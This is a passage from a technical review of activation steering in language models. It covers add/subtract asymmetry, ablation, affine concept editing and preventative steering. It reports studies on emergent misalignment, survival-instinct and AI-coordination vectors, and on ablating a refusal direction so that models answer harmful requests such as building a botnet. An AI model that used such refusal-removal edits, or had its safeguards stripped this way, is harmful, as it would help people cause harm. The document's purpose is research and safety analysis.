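In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) report the largest survey of baselines and steering gains so far. They built vectors for 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover general style and personality, therapist conduct, teaching young children, and acting as an agent that carries out tasks.

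The researchers added each vector at coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and gpt-oss-20b rated the answers from 0 to 100. A trait counts as "natural" if its baseline is at least 70 and the strongest coefficient adds no more than 10 points. It counts as "steerable" if its baseline is below 70 and the gain is at least 10 points. It counts as "intractable" if its baseline is below 70 and the gain is less than 10 points, or if the researchers could not build a usable vector for it.

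| Domain | Traits | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Mean gain | Natural in gpt-oss-20b | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 9 | 9 | 3.78 | 9 | 2.42 |
| Teaching | 8 | 6 | 8.09 | 7 | 3.66 |
| Therapist | 17 | 6 | 18.39 | 6 | 11.56 |
| General | 19 | 3 | 21.36 | 7 | 11.30 |

All nine agentic traits, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and collaborative, were natural in both models, and adding their vectors had almost no effect. The largest gains in Qwen3-8B were in traits it seldom shows, with hyperbole rising by 42 points and impoliteness by 41. Part of the pattern in the table follows from the definitions, because a trait that gains much can't count as natural. But the high baselines of the agentic traits are a separate finding, and they leave room for an increase of at most 30 points.

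Zeng and colleagues conclude that agentic behavior is built into the models as a default, rather than being a dormant direction that steering could amplify. That may be true, but the scoring scale could also explain the ratings. If a judge gives an unedited answer 95 out of 100 for being goal-oriented, it can add only five points for a steered answer that is far more so. A better test would be to ask the judge which of two answers, one steered and one not, is more goal-oriented.

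A ceiling can shrink a gain to zero, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. In the survey, adding the humor vector to gpt-oss-20b lowered its humor score by 27 points, averaged over the layers tested. This is probably because the vector damaged the text. In Qwen2.5, too much of a humor vector made the text incoherent and lowered the humor score. A low baseline also doesn't guarantee a large gain. Four of the general traits in gpt-oss-20b were intractable, even though their scores had room to rise.

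The survey contains no negative coefficients, so it supports only the ceiling half of the argument. If the floor works the same way, subtracting the hyperbole vector should have little effect, while subtracting an agentic vector should have a large one. The researchers list the lack of negative sweeps and of random vectors for comparison among their limitations. The closest evidence is from Qwen2.5, where the calm vector had almost no effect when added and a very large one when subtracted.

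The therapist traits suggest why weak subtraction comes up so often. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. All six natural traits were among the desirable ones. This is one person's judgment, but it fits the aim of post-training, which is to make good conduct common and bad conduct rare. Safety researchers mostly build vectors for bad conduct and then try to subtract them, so the baseline score is often already near the bottom of the scale.

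### Skewed baselines when steering by prompt

The same skew appears when models are steered with prompts instead of edits to their activations. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* tests six chat models on 32 traits and opinions. The researchers put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job" in the system prompt as principles, then asked the model whether it would say other statements. Each trait has a positive and a negative end, and the score is the estimated probability that an answer matches the positive end.

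Llama 3 8B's baseline scores leaned toward the positive end of the scale. It scored above 0.9 on 13 of the 32 traits, including 0.98 for agreeableness and 0.99 for liberal politics, and below 0.2 on none. A single steering statement moved its score by an average of 0.22 toward the positive end and 0.56 toward the negative end.

The paper describes its index as the degree of steering relative to the room available, but the formula divides by the length of the full scale in both directions. A trait with a baseline of 0.98 can therefore score at most about 0.02 for positive steering, against 0.98 for negative steering. Dividing by the room in each direction gives a different picture:

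| Model | Mean baseline | Positive move | Share of room | Negative move | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 88% | 0.56 | 75% |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 40% | 0.31 | 41% |
| Granite 13B | 0.72 | 0.12 | 43% | 0.15 | 21% |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 0.05 | 15% | 0.16 | 24% |

These shares are rough, because the mean baselines cover all 32 traits while the average moves cover only four of the eight trait groups. Even so, the skewed baselines seem to explain all of the asymmetry in Llama 3 and Phi-3 mini. Relative to the room available, Granite 13B moved more easily in the positive direction, and only Granite 7B still moved more easily in the negative direction.

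Dividing a change by the room available for it magnifies small errors near the end of a scale. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% counts as half of the largest possible increase.

### Log-odds and the asymmetry index

When the score is a probability, comparing changes in log-odds removes the distortion in the opening example, where both shifts are 2 by construction. It can also be applied to real results. Here are four of the multiple-choice scores that Panickssery and colleagues reported for Llama 2, with both kinds of change at coefficients of +1 and −1:

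| Behavior and model | Baseline | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, 7B | 64% | +27, −44 | +1.74, −1.96 |
| Myopic reward, 13B, with a prompt asking for it | 81% | +13, −33 | +1.30, −1.53 |
| AI coordination, 7B | 30% | +45, −15 | +1.95, −0.89 |
| Survival instinct, 13B | 35% | +28, −7 | +1.15, −0.33 |

The scoring scale explains some of the asymmetries in Llama 2, but not all. Converting average probabilities to log-odds removes most of the asymmetry for corrigibility and prompted myopia. It leaves the asymmetry almost intact for AI coordination and survival instinct, where addition is still two to three and a half times as strong as subtraction. The conversion is approximate, because the log-odds of an average probability aren't the average of the log-odds, but the difference between these two pairs of behaviors is large enough to matter.

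Log-odds also have a floor when the rate comes from counting answers. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* uses a standard correction that adds half an answer to each count. If none of 50 answers shows the behavior, the corrected log-odds are −4.6. A model that starts by showing the behavior in two of 50 answers can therefore fall by at most 1.7 but rise by up to 7.6. The floor is lower when there are more answers. Reading the probabilities directly from the model, as in the multiple-choice tests, avoids it.

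The same paper defines an index for comparing asymmetries between models that respond with different strength. If s(A) is the change in log-odds toward option A after a push toward A, and s(B) is the same for B, the index is

[s(B) − s(A)] / [|s(A)| + |s(B)| + 0.01].

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. In the paper's invented example, where the log-odds shift by 0.98 toward the young and 0.20 toward the old, the index is (0.20 − 0.98) / 1.19, or −0.66. The index is zero when both pushes work equally well, and close to −1 or 1 when only one of them works. For a behavior direction, A can stand for less of the behavior and B for more, so a positive index means addition is stronger than subtraction.

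Because the index is a ratio, it can be misleading when a push toward one option has the opposite effect. In one of the paper's pilot tests, GPT-5.2 chose which of two groups of visa applicants to process first, one affiliated with an Islamic center and the other with a Christian parish. A sentence saying that the office usually favored the Islamic center made the model choose that group less often. A matching sentence about the parish cut the parish group's share from 89% to 11%. The shifts were −1.80 and −4.18, which gives an index of about −0.40. That value would usually mean that the model is easier to steer toward the Islamic center, but each sentence made the model less likely to choose the group it favored. Readers need to see the two separate shifts alongside the index to recognize such cases.

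The audit's main results also show that baselines don't explain all of the asymmetry. The researchers added short cues to prompts about moral choices, such as which group of people to save, and tested five families of models. Among conditions where the choice without a cue was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, the asymmetry in log-odds was still significant in 44% for the life-saving questions and 39% for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. It was significant in only 9% for a third benchmark, of everyday dilemmas, though a neutral baseline is harder to define there.

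A floor or ceiling can't easily produce an asymmetry when the baseline is 50%, unless that figure is the average of a lopsided mix of questions. Across 1,498 conditions, the baseline's distance from 50% explained only 16% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. The direction of the asymmetry also varied between datasets. On BBQ, models were easier to push away from the option they already preferred, while on the life-saving questions they were easier to push further toward it. These results come from prompts, so the proportions may be quite different for steering vectors.

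### Slopes and horizontal shifts

The steerability slope of Tan and colleagues hides asymmetry because it averages the slopes of two best-fit lines through the baseline, one for positive coefficients and one for negative. Suppose that in the opening example a coefficient of 1 shifts the log-odds by 2. The slopes are then 22.2 points per unit on the positive side and 4.1 on the negative side, and the combined slope is 13.1. For the behavior that starts at +3, the two slopes swap, so its steerability is also 13.1 even though its asymmetry is exactly opposite.

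Their score is the difference between two logits, which equals the log-odds when there are only two options. The probability scale could not have caused an asymmetry in this score, so one would be more interesting than an asymmetry in percentage points. However, the single slope doesn't show whether there is an asymmetry. A slope near zero could mean that the vector had no effect, or that adding and subtracting it both raised the score.

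Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed the same slope for six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They wanted to predict from the activations alone which vectors would work. Their best predictor was the squared distance between the two groups' means, divided by the total variance within the groups, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope. This result is useful for steering in general, but it leaves open whether a well-separated behavior is easy to add, easy to remove or both. Fitting the two sides separately would answer that from the same data.

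Comparing models by the ratio of their steering effects can also mislead, because the ratio can change with the size of the push. If two models have the same S-shaped response but start at log-odds of −3 and 0, a push of +2 raises the first model's rate by 22.2 percentage points and the second's by 38.1, a ratio of 0.58. A push of +6 raises them by 90.5 and 49.8 points, a ratio of 1.8. The first model therefore looks less steerable than the second under the smaller push and more steerable under the larger one. The horizontal distance between the curves stays constant, because the first model always needs an extra push of 3 to reach the same rate as the second.

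Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found such reversals when comparing models in ordinary chat with the same models working as agents that call tools. In all five cases suitable for the test, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. Pinto proposes comparing midpoints instead, meaning the coefficient at which each fitted curve is halfway between its lower and upper limits. In the Qwen case, the midpoint was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in the agent, so the agent needed a smaller coefficient. For Llama 3.1 8B, the midpoint was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the agent.

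A horizontal shift described the difference between chat and agent better than a vertical rescaling in all five cases, or in four under a stricter check. In three cases, the size of the shift depended on whether it was measured low or high on the curve, so the curves weren't exact shifted copies of each other.

The same approach could separate a baseline effect from other causes of asymmetry. A researcher would test both signs, fit one S-shaped curve to all the scores, and see where a coefficient of zero falls on it. If the curve fits both sides, the model's starting point is enough to explain the unequal effects. If the scores on the negative side level off early or turn back up, another cause is involved. Even a good fit wouldn't prove that the scoring scale is responsible, since saturation inside the network can also produce an S-shape.

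Estimating a midpoint requires testing a wide range of coefficients, which makes incoherent text more likely. In one agent experiment with OLMo 2 7B, the response rose to 0.995 and then fell to about zero at a higher coefficient. The fitted curve placed the midpoint within that fall, implying a shift of +20.4, while the point where the response actually crossed one half implied a shift of −3.6. Pinto excluded this case.

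### Why suppression needs a random control

A high baseline also complicates measuring suppression, because almost any disturbance can make a common output less common. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. An attribution graph maps the internal features, or learned components of the computation, that contributed to a model's answer. Birardi and Paulo used graphs from Google's Gemma-2-2B and sorted the features in each one into groups with labels such as "Texas" or "Austin".

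To test the labels, they tried to swap one answer for another. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and amplified those for, say, California. The swap succeeds if the model answers Sacramento. As a control, they repeated each edit with randomly chosen features from outside the labeled groups, matching the number of features in every layer. They ran the same tests on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

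| Domain | Original answer gone, labeled | Original answer gone, random | New answer appears, labeled | New answer appears, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Edits to the labeled features removed the original capital in 92.8% of cases, but control edits to random features removed it in 83.4%, so the labels account for at most a small part of the success. In the other three domains, the random edits removed the original answer more often than the labeled ones did. The appearance of the new answer is much better evidence that the labels are right, since random edits hardly ever produced it.

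Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing an answer only requires disrupting the computation behind it, while producing a particular new answer requires making it more likely than every other possible output. In most state-capital cases, the labeled edit removed the old answer without producing the new one, and the model wrote something generic or incoherent.

Different baselines explain most of the apparent conflict between the claim that "suppression is easy" and the finding that subtraction is often weak. The unedited model already tends to give the original answer, so the probability of that answer can drop a lot, while the probability of the new answer starts near zero. A rarely shown behavior such as carelessness also starts near zero, so subtracting its vector has little room to reduce it.

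Every edit in the experiment suppressed some features and strongly amplified others, and either change could have destroyed the original answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction. It also tested facts, which a single wrong word can make incorrect, whereas sycophancy can survive considerable rewording. But the random vectors that lowered sycophancy in Qwen 3 suggest the same problem with a behavior direction.

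## The default activation and the choice of zero

Directional ablation sets every token's projection to zero, but a projection of zero does not necessarily mean that the behavior is absent. Typical activations often lie far from zero, and Marshall and colleagues add that most behaviors have a default level other than "none", so the projection of ordinary text can be well above or below zero.

Suppose the average projection is −2 on ordinary text and +4 on text with the behavior, so the difference in means has length 6. The edits move the two averages as follows:

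| Edit | Ordinary text | Text with the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +4 |
| Addition of 6 | +4 | +10 |
| Subtraction of 6 | −8 | −2 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Offset ablation to −2 | −2 | −2 |

Ablation lowers the average activation of text with the behavior from 4 to 0, removing only 4 of the 6 units that separate it from ordinary text. It also raises the average for ordinary text from −2 to 0, a third of the way toward the behavior. Offset ablation removes all 6 units and leaves the average for ordinary text at −2, though it still changes tokens whose activations are above or below −2. Subtraction also brings the average for text with the behavior to −2, but it lowers the average for ordinary text to −8, where neither kind of text normally lies.

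### The affine decomposition

Reading the amount of a behavior straight from the projection treats it as a linear function of the activation, which has to be zero at the zero vector. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero can lie elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues choose a reference activation h₀ with a known level of the behavior and measure from there:

h = h₀ + p + a·d.

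Here d is the difference in means, p is the part of h − h₀ at right angles to d, and a is the amount of the behavior relative to h₀:

a = (h − h₀)·u / ‖d‖.

If h₀ is the zero vector, ordinary text in the example has a = −1/3 and text with the behavior has a = 2/3. If h₀ is μ₋, the mean without the behavior, the amounts are 0 and 1.

Offset ablation sets a to zero and changes nothing else:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + (h₀·u)u.

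Affine concept editing also adds back a chosen amount of the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u + (h₀·u)u + αd.

Marshall and colleagues derive the constants in this formula from two requirements. At α = 0, the edited activations should have the same average projection as examples without the behavior, and at α = 1 they should match examples with it. Any edit of this kind gives every token the projection c + αL, for some numbers c and L. In the example, the first requirement makes c equal to −2, the projection of μ₋, so h₀ has to have that projection too. The second makes c + L equal to 4, so L is 6. This is the length of the full difference in means, so d has to be that difference.

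In affine concept editing, α sets where the projection ends up, not how far it moves. Setting α to 0 puts every token at −2, 0.5 puts every token at +1, and 1 puts every token at +4. Since α = 0 still edits the activations, anyone measuring asymmetry has to test the unedited model separately to get a baseline score.

In the example, plain ablation is the same as affine concept editing with α = 1/3. Some researchers have restored a behavior after ablation by adding d back. In the example, this puts every token at +6, which is 2 above the average for text with the behavior.

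### What the position of zero predicts

Adding the same amount to both averages leaves the difference in means unchanged, so addition and subtraction shift activations exactly as before. But it can completely change what ablation does. Here are three hypothetical models with the same behavior direction:

| Ordinary text | Text with the behavior | Equivalent α for ablation | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
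| −2 | +4 | 0.33 | Removes two thirds of the difference, raises ordinary text slightly |
| −10 | −4 | 1.67 | Raises both, past the normal level of the behavior |
| +10 | +16 | −1.67 | Lowers both, far below ordinary text |

In the second model, ablation should induce the behavior it was meant to remove. In the third, it should suppress the behavior at least as strongly as subtraction, with a similar or greater risk of damaging the text. A researcher can tell which case applies by measuring the two average projections, which requires no steering.

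The default activation could also make addition and subtraction unequal if later layers respond nonlinearly. When a model seldom shows the behavior, most of its tokens have projections near −2. Adding 6 moves them to +4, a normal value for text with the behavior. Subtracting 6 moves them to −8, which is rare in the unedited model. Because the model already shows little of the behavior at −2, subtraction may barely change the behavior score and still harm the text. The asymmetry is reversed when a model usually shows the behavior. Its tokens start near +4, so subtraction moves them to −2 and addition moves them to +10.

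This fits the pattern in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, where subtraction was usually weaker than addition at low baselines and never weaker at high ones. But limited room on the scoring scale would also produce that pattern, so the results are consistent with both explanations. The asymmetries for AI coordination and survival instinct remained after conversion to log-odds, which is better evidence that the default activation plays a role.

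The prediction about damage has less support. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell sooner under addition than under subtraction. Some of their prompts already asked for the persona, which would have put the starting projection nearer +4 than −2. But a normal projection along one direction is probably not enough to keep text fluent.

### Refusal in ten models

Marshall and colleagues tested affine concept editing on refusal in ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They edited the activations of every token at one layer near the middle of each model. The prompts were harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They used Llama 3 70B Instruct to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

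They wanted a given α to produce the same amount of refusal whatever the prompt, which they call standardized steering. A fixed shift preserves the difference in projection between harmful and harmless prompts, while affine concept editing removes it.

In one example, Llama 3 8B is given two separate prompts, a request for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and a request for advice on changing careers. With affine editing, the model starts answering both at α = 0 and refuses both at α = 1. The researchers contrast this with ordinary addition at α = 0, where the model refuses only the botnet request. That contrast is weak evidence because ordinary addition at α = 0 makes no edit. Refusal rates across a range of α are better evidence. They depended less on the type of prompt under affine editing than under addition, even in models where no method fully controlled refusal.

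The control was imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, the two kinds of prompt behaved almost identically only at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. In the running example, those values correspond to projections of −5 and +7, so moving the projection to the average of ordinary text didn't quite remove the behavior. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or that ablation may not fully erase the information. A more thorough method of linear erasure didn't improve their results and often made them worse. Later layers may also still detect a harmful request from the rest of the activation, which the edit leaves intact.

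Plain ablation failed most clearly on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. After directional ablation, it answered the botnet request with a string of digits and word fragments. After affine editing at α = 0, it wrote coherent instructions. The researchers found from its activations that plain ablation was a much stronger edit in this model than in Llama 2, which would happen if typical projections lay far from zero. This result covers one model and one behavior, and ablation has worked well on refusal in many transformers, so zero seems to be an acceptable choice for only some directions.

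### Ablating or adding a direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with security flaws, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Two methods for preventing it edit the model's activations only during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the projections on unwanted directions to zero. Preventative steering, from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, adds the unwanted direction. Both can reduce the unwanted trait, which is puzzling because the two edits seem to be opposites.

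The running example helps explain why adding a direction can protect a model. Suppose the model predicts the training texts best when its projection is +4, but its projection on them before training is −2. Suppose also that training changes only this projection and stops when the edited value reaches +4.

| Edit during training | Projection at the start | Change needed | Projection without the edit, after training |
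|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Addition of 6 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| Addition of 10 | +8 | −4 | −6 |
| Subtraction of 6 | −8 | +12 | +10 |
| Ablation to 0 | 0 | +4, but blocked | −2 |
| Offset ablation to −2 | −2 | +6, but blocked | −2 |

Adding 6 supplies the whole change, so the model has nothing to learn along this direction. Adding more than 6 makes training shift the model in the opposite direction. Subtracting during training has the opposite effect from subtracting during text generation, because the model learns to compensate for the edit and the compensation remains when the edit is removed. Both forms of ablation block learning along the direction because they replace the projection with a constant. Changing the original projection then has no effect on the output, so the gradient, which training uses to update the model, is zero along the direction.

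Experiments support the rows for addition and subtraction. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers, then measured its projection on the evil vector with no edit in place. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the projection by 5.7, while preventative steering with a coefficient of 2 left it 7.0 below that of the original model. The training texts were easiest to predict at a coefficient of 0.75, so training had to counteract the excess. Preventative steering reduced the evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 at a coefficient of 2, and to 2.8 at a coefficient of 9.

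In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on bad medical advice, which made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they subtracted the misalignment direction during this training, the rate rose to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. Random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase came from the direction and not from disturbing the model in general. They describe this result as the mirror image of preventative steering.

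#### The dispute over zero

An appendix to *Persona vectors* (J.1) proposes that concept ablation fine-tuning works on evil and sycophancy because it acts as preventative steering, adding some of the trait it appears to remove. Before fine-tuning, the model had negative projections on those directions, so setting the projections to zero raised them. In the running example, ablation raises the projection from −2 to 0, a third of the increase that adding 6 would produce.

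The developers of concept ablation fine-tuning agreed that zero is an arbitrary choice. They said any constant would block the gradient, which was their purpose, but accepted that the choice can also matter in the way Anthropic described. They then tested the two effects separately on the Qwen and Mistral models from their original paper. Changing the activations while letting the gradient through protected one model almost as well as the full method did, but did not protect the other at all. For the second model, blocking only the gradient recovered most of the benefit.

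Anthropic's explanation may therefore be right for one of these models, but it can't be right for both. Even for that model, the experiment doesn't show that ablation moved activations toward misalignment. A simple check would be to ablate the directions in the untrained model and see whether its answers become more or less misaligned.

Later experiments suggest that the gradient explanation is also incomplete. Grant and colleagues removed the gradient along the evil vector at every layer without changing the activations. After one pass through the evil data, the model scored 89.6 for evil, compared with 90.0 after normal training. Forcing the gradient to push against the vector lowered the score to 0.5, though sustaining this made the model somewhat less coherent. Concept ablation fine-tuning usually blocks several directions, which may be harder for training to work around than blocking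 one.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set the projections on a group of persona directions to zero while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while doing the same to an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona directions from the weight updates, while leaving the activations intact, had almost no effect, though that run trained fewer parts of the model.

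This is strong evidence that the chosen directions matter, but it doesn't settle the dispute about zero. The activations may have had much smaller projections onto the random directions, so setting those projections to zero could have been a far smaller edit. Repeating the experiment with offset ablation would help settle the dispute, because it blocks the gradient without moving the average projection. The protection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, which is fine for bad advice but would be a serious drawback for a useful skill that a developer wanted to keep.

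#### How well each method works

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on nine tasks whose training data contained one trait to learn and another to avoid, such as speaking French and emergent misalignment. Preventative steering offered one of the best trade-offs among existing methods, and concept ablation fine-tuning did worse on average. The results varied a lot between tasks and had wide confidence intervals, so they don't establish a general ranking.

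Preventative steering's advantage over later subtraction, which Anthropic found on MMLU, also holds for newly learned facts. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which raised its accuracy on them to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Subtracting the hallucination vector during generation returned hallucination to its original level but cut accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount and kept accuracy at 79%.

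Chen and Arditi also used preventative steering while training on correct medical advice, which doesn't encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero. We would expect this from the running example. If the data fit a projection of −2 and the edit adds 6, training has to lower the model's own projection to −8. So preventative steering can leave a model with an unusually low projection, as subtraction does, although here it barely affected MMLU accuracy.

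The method doesn't always work so well. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three Qwen and Llama models to be sycophantic or to hallucinate, which gave trait scores of 89 to 100. At the largest coefficient they tried, preventative steering lowered sycophancy scores to 28–76, but hallucination scores only to 70–95. They edited a single layer, while Chen and Arditi edited every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

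Coherence and MMLU accuracy hardly changed in these tests, but refusal did. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, models trained on the hallucination data complied with 61% to 91% of requests. Adding the hallucination vector during training cut this to between 4% and 22%, a much larger change than in hallucination itself. The vector may partly have restored refusal that the hallucination data seem to have weakened. This side effect is welcome, but it shows that an edit can change more than its target even when MMLU accuracy is stable.

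### Setting the projection to a target

Some recent methods for editing a model during generation set the projection to a target or make the size of the shift depend on the projection. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a fixed shift with setting the projection to a target in three text-to-speech systems. These systems are useful test cases because speaking rate is easy to measure and they generate speech one token at a time, much as language models generate text.

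The researchers made faster and slower copies of 500 recordings and used the difference between the fast and slow means as the direction. They measured projections from the mean of the original recordings. This neutral mean was consistently not halfway between the fast and slow means, so neither zero nor the midpoint could represent normal speech.

Verdini and colleagues use an edit they call clamping, which sets the projection to a chosen distance from neutral. It is mathematically the same as affine concept editing with neutral speech as the reference. They point out that a different reference would only shift the scale of targets by a constant. The choice of zero therefore doesn't matter when a researcher tests a range of targets, but it determines the entire edit in ablation, which tests only one.

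They compared the methods at a strong setting for slow speech. Each cell gives words per second and the percentage of words that a speech recognizer got wrong:

| System | Unedited | Fixed shift | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.54, 6.6% | 0.56, 86.1% | 2.14, 8.6% |
| MOSS-TTS | 3.48, 13.5% | 0.67, 40.6% | 2.05, 9.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 3.44, 7.3% | 2.13, 55.3% | 2.46, 16.2% |

With the fixed shift, 92% of Qwen3-TTS outputs never ended. Clamping kept all three systems intelligible while still slowing them considerably.

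Both edits give neutral speech the same average projection at first, so initial strength can't explain the difference. Verdini and colleagues attribute it to accumulation. Each slowed token becomes part of the input for the next one, and a fixed shift keeps slowing the speech even when it is already slow enough. Clamping makes a smaller correction as the projection nears the target, and corrects in the opposite direction after an overshoot.

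The same fixed shift did less damage in the fast direction, so subtraction was the more destructive edit in this case, although a system trained on different recordings might have behaved differently. For moderate changes in speed, the better method depended on the system.

Herbster and colleagues restricted this approach to tokens that their honesty classifier labels dishonest, leaving the others unchanged. The classifier's decision boundary is the projection at which it switches from one label to the other. One method moves the projection of each dishonest token to a target based on the honest average. The other reflects the projection across the boundary, so tokens farther from the boundary move more.

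Herbster and colleagues steered toward desirable traits, but the same edits can reduce an unwanted one. If the boundary in the running example is at +1, halfway between the two averages, the mirror edit changes a projection ρ above the boundary to

ρ′ = ρ − 2α(ρ − 1).

At α = 1 this is a full reflection, and at α = 0.5 it stops at the boundary. Five tokens would move as follows:

| Projection before | Subtraction of 6 | Target of −2 | Mirror, α = 1 |
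|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | 1 | −2 | −5 |

Subtraction is too strong for tokens without the behavior and too weak for the token at 7, which it leaves on the boundary. The target edit corrects both problems but, unlike the mirror edit, it creates a jump at the boundary. A token at 0.9 does not change, while one at 1.1 drops to −2.

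Herbster and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts that told the models to hide their mistakes or to dismiss people in distress. On single answers from Llama, a fixed shift did about as well as the other two methods. All three raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. Coherence was similar partly because they chose settings that kept it within 10% of its normal level.

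The fixed shift reduced general abilities the most, as measured by MMLU and two benchmarks of open-ended answers, and made the models repeat themselves in longer conversations. The mirror edit preserved abilities best. The target edit did nearly as well, reducing abilities only when it steered Llama toward honesty.

A fixed shift can therefore change the average behavior well enough, and much of its harm probably comes from tokens that needed a smaller correction or none. Both new methods skip some tokens and adjust the size of the edit, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Clamping skips no tokens and still prevented the collapse in slow speech, so adjusting the size can be enough when a fixed shift would accumulate.

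## Subtraction and directional ablation compared

Two edits can suppress a behavior equally well but differ greatly in how much they harm the model's performance on other text. The best-known comparison is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The paper used the difference between the models' mean activations on harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Ablating it and subtracting it both made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, by about the same amount.

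The side effects were less equal. The researchers measured cross-entropy loss on The Pile (a collection of web text), on answers from the Alpaca dataset, and on answers that each unedited model had written itself. These are the averages over the 13 models:

| Text | Unedited loss | Change after ablation | Change after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.56 | +0.004 | +0.160 |
| Alpaca answers | 1.83 | +0.010 | +0.093 |
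| The model's own answers | 0.19 | +0.023 | +0.313 |

On its own answers, the average model gave each next token a typical probability of 83%. Ablation lowered this to 81% and subtraction to 61%. Subtraction raised the loss on these answers in every model, to between 2.0 and 3.9 times its original value. The Alpaca results are more mixed, and subtraction gave a slightly lower loss than ablation in four of the five Llama models. But the models hadn't written the Alpaca answers, so predicting them well doesn't show that an edit left normal behavior intact.

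Arditi and colleagues explain the difference with a plot of activations from Gemma 7B. Subtraction moves the activations for harmful requests to where those for harmless requests normally lie, but it also moves the harmless ones just as far, out of their usual range. Ablation also lowers the harmful ones but moves the harmless ones much less, as in the earlier example with averages of −2 and +4.

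Ablation did less damage than subtraction, even though it was applied at every layer and subtraction at only one. But the comparison favored ablation, because the researchers selected each direction partly for how well ablating it worked and tested subtraction only with the full difference in means. Subtracting a smaller amount might have suppressed refusal with less damage.

Ablation had side effects too. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, while other benchmarks changed by less than 1% on average. When asked why the government hides that UFOs are alien ships, the unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited model offered reasons for the secrecy. The researchers note that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies and stereotypes, topics on which a model without safety guardrails may well answer differently. A small change in loss therefore doesn't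 guarantee that only the target behavior changed.

### An exact formula for the last layer

It is possible to calculate exactly how ablation changes the output if the edit comes after the final layer. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, do this for models that use a common form of normalization. Only two steps remain at that point. Normalization rescales the activation h to a standard length, and a linear map turns the result into logits. If W is the linear map, including the fixed weights of the normalization step, and n is the number of entries in h, the logits are

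ℓ(h) = √n · Wh / ‖h‖.

Ablation replaces h with h′ = h − (h·u)u. Because W is linear,

Wh′ = Wh − (h·u)Wu.

The vector f = Wu has one number for each word or word piece in the vocabulary, and it is the same for every prompt. Dang and Ngo call it the footprint of the direction. Let c = (h·u)/‖h‖, the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction. The edited activation has length ‖h‖√(1 − c²), so

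ℓ(h′) = [ℓ(h) − √n · c · f] / √(1 − c²).

The denominator is the same for the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't affect which word scores highest. If the model always picks the top-scoring word, ablation therefore has the same effect as adding a fixed bias, multiplied by the cosine, to the logits. The footprint determines which words become more or less likely, and the cosine determines how strongly. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited answer on 96.1% of prompts across eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

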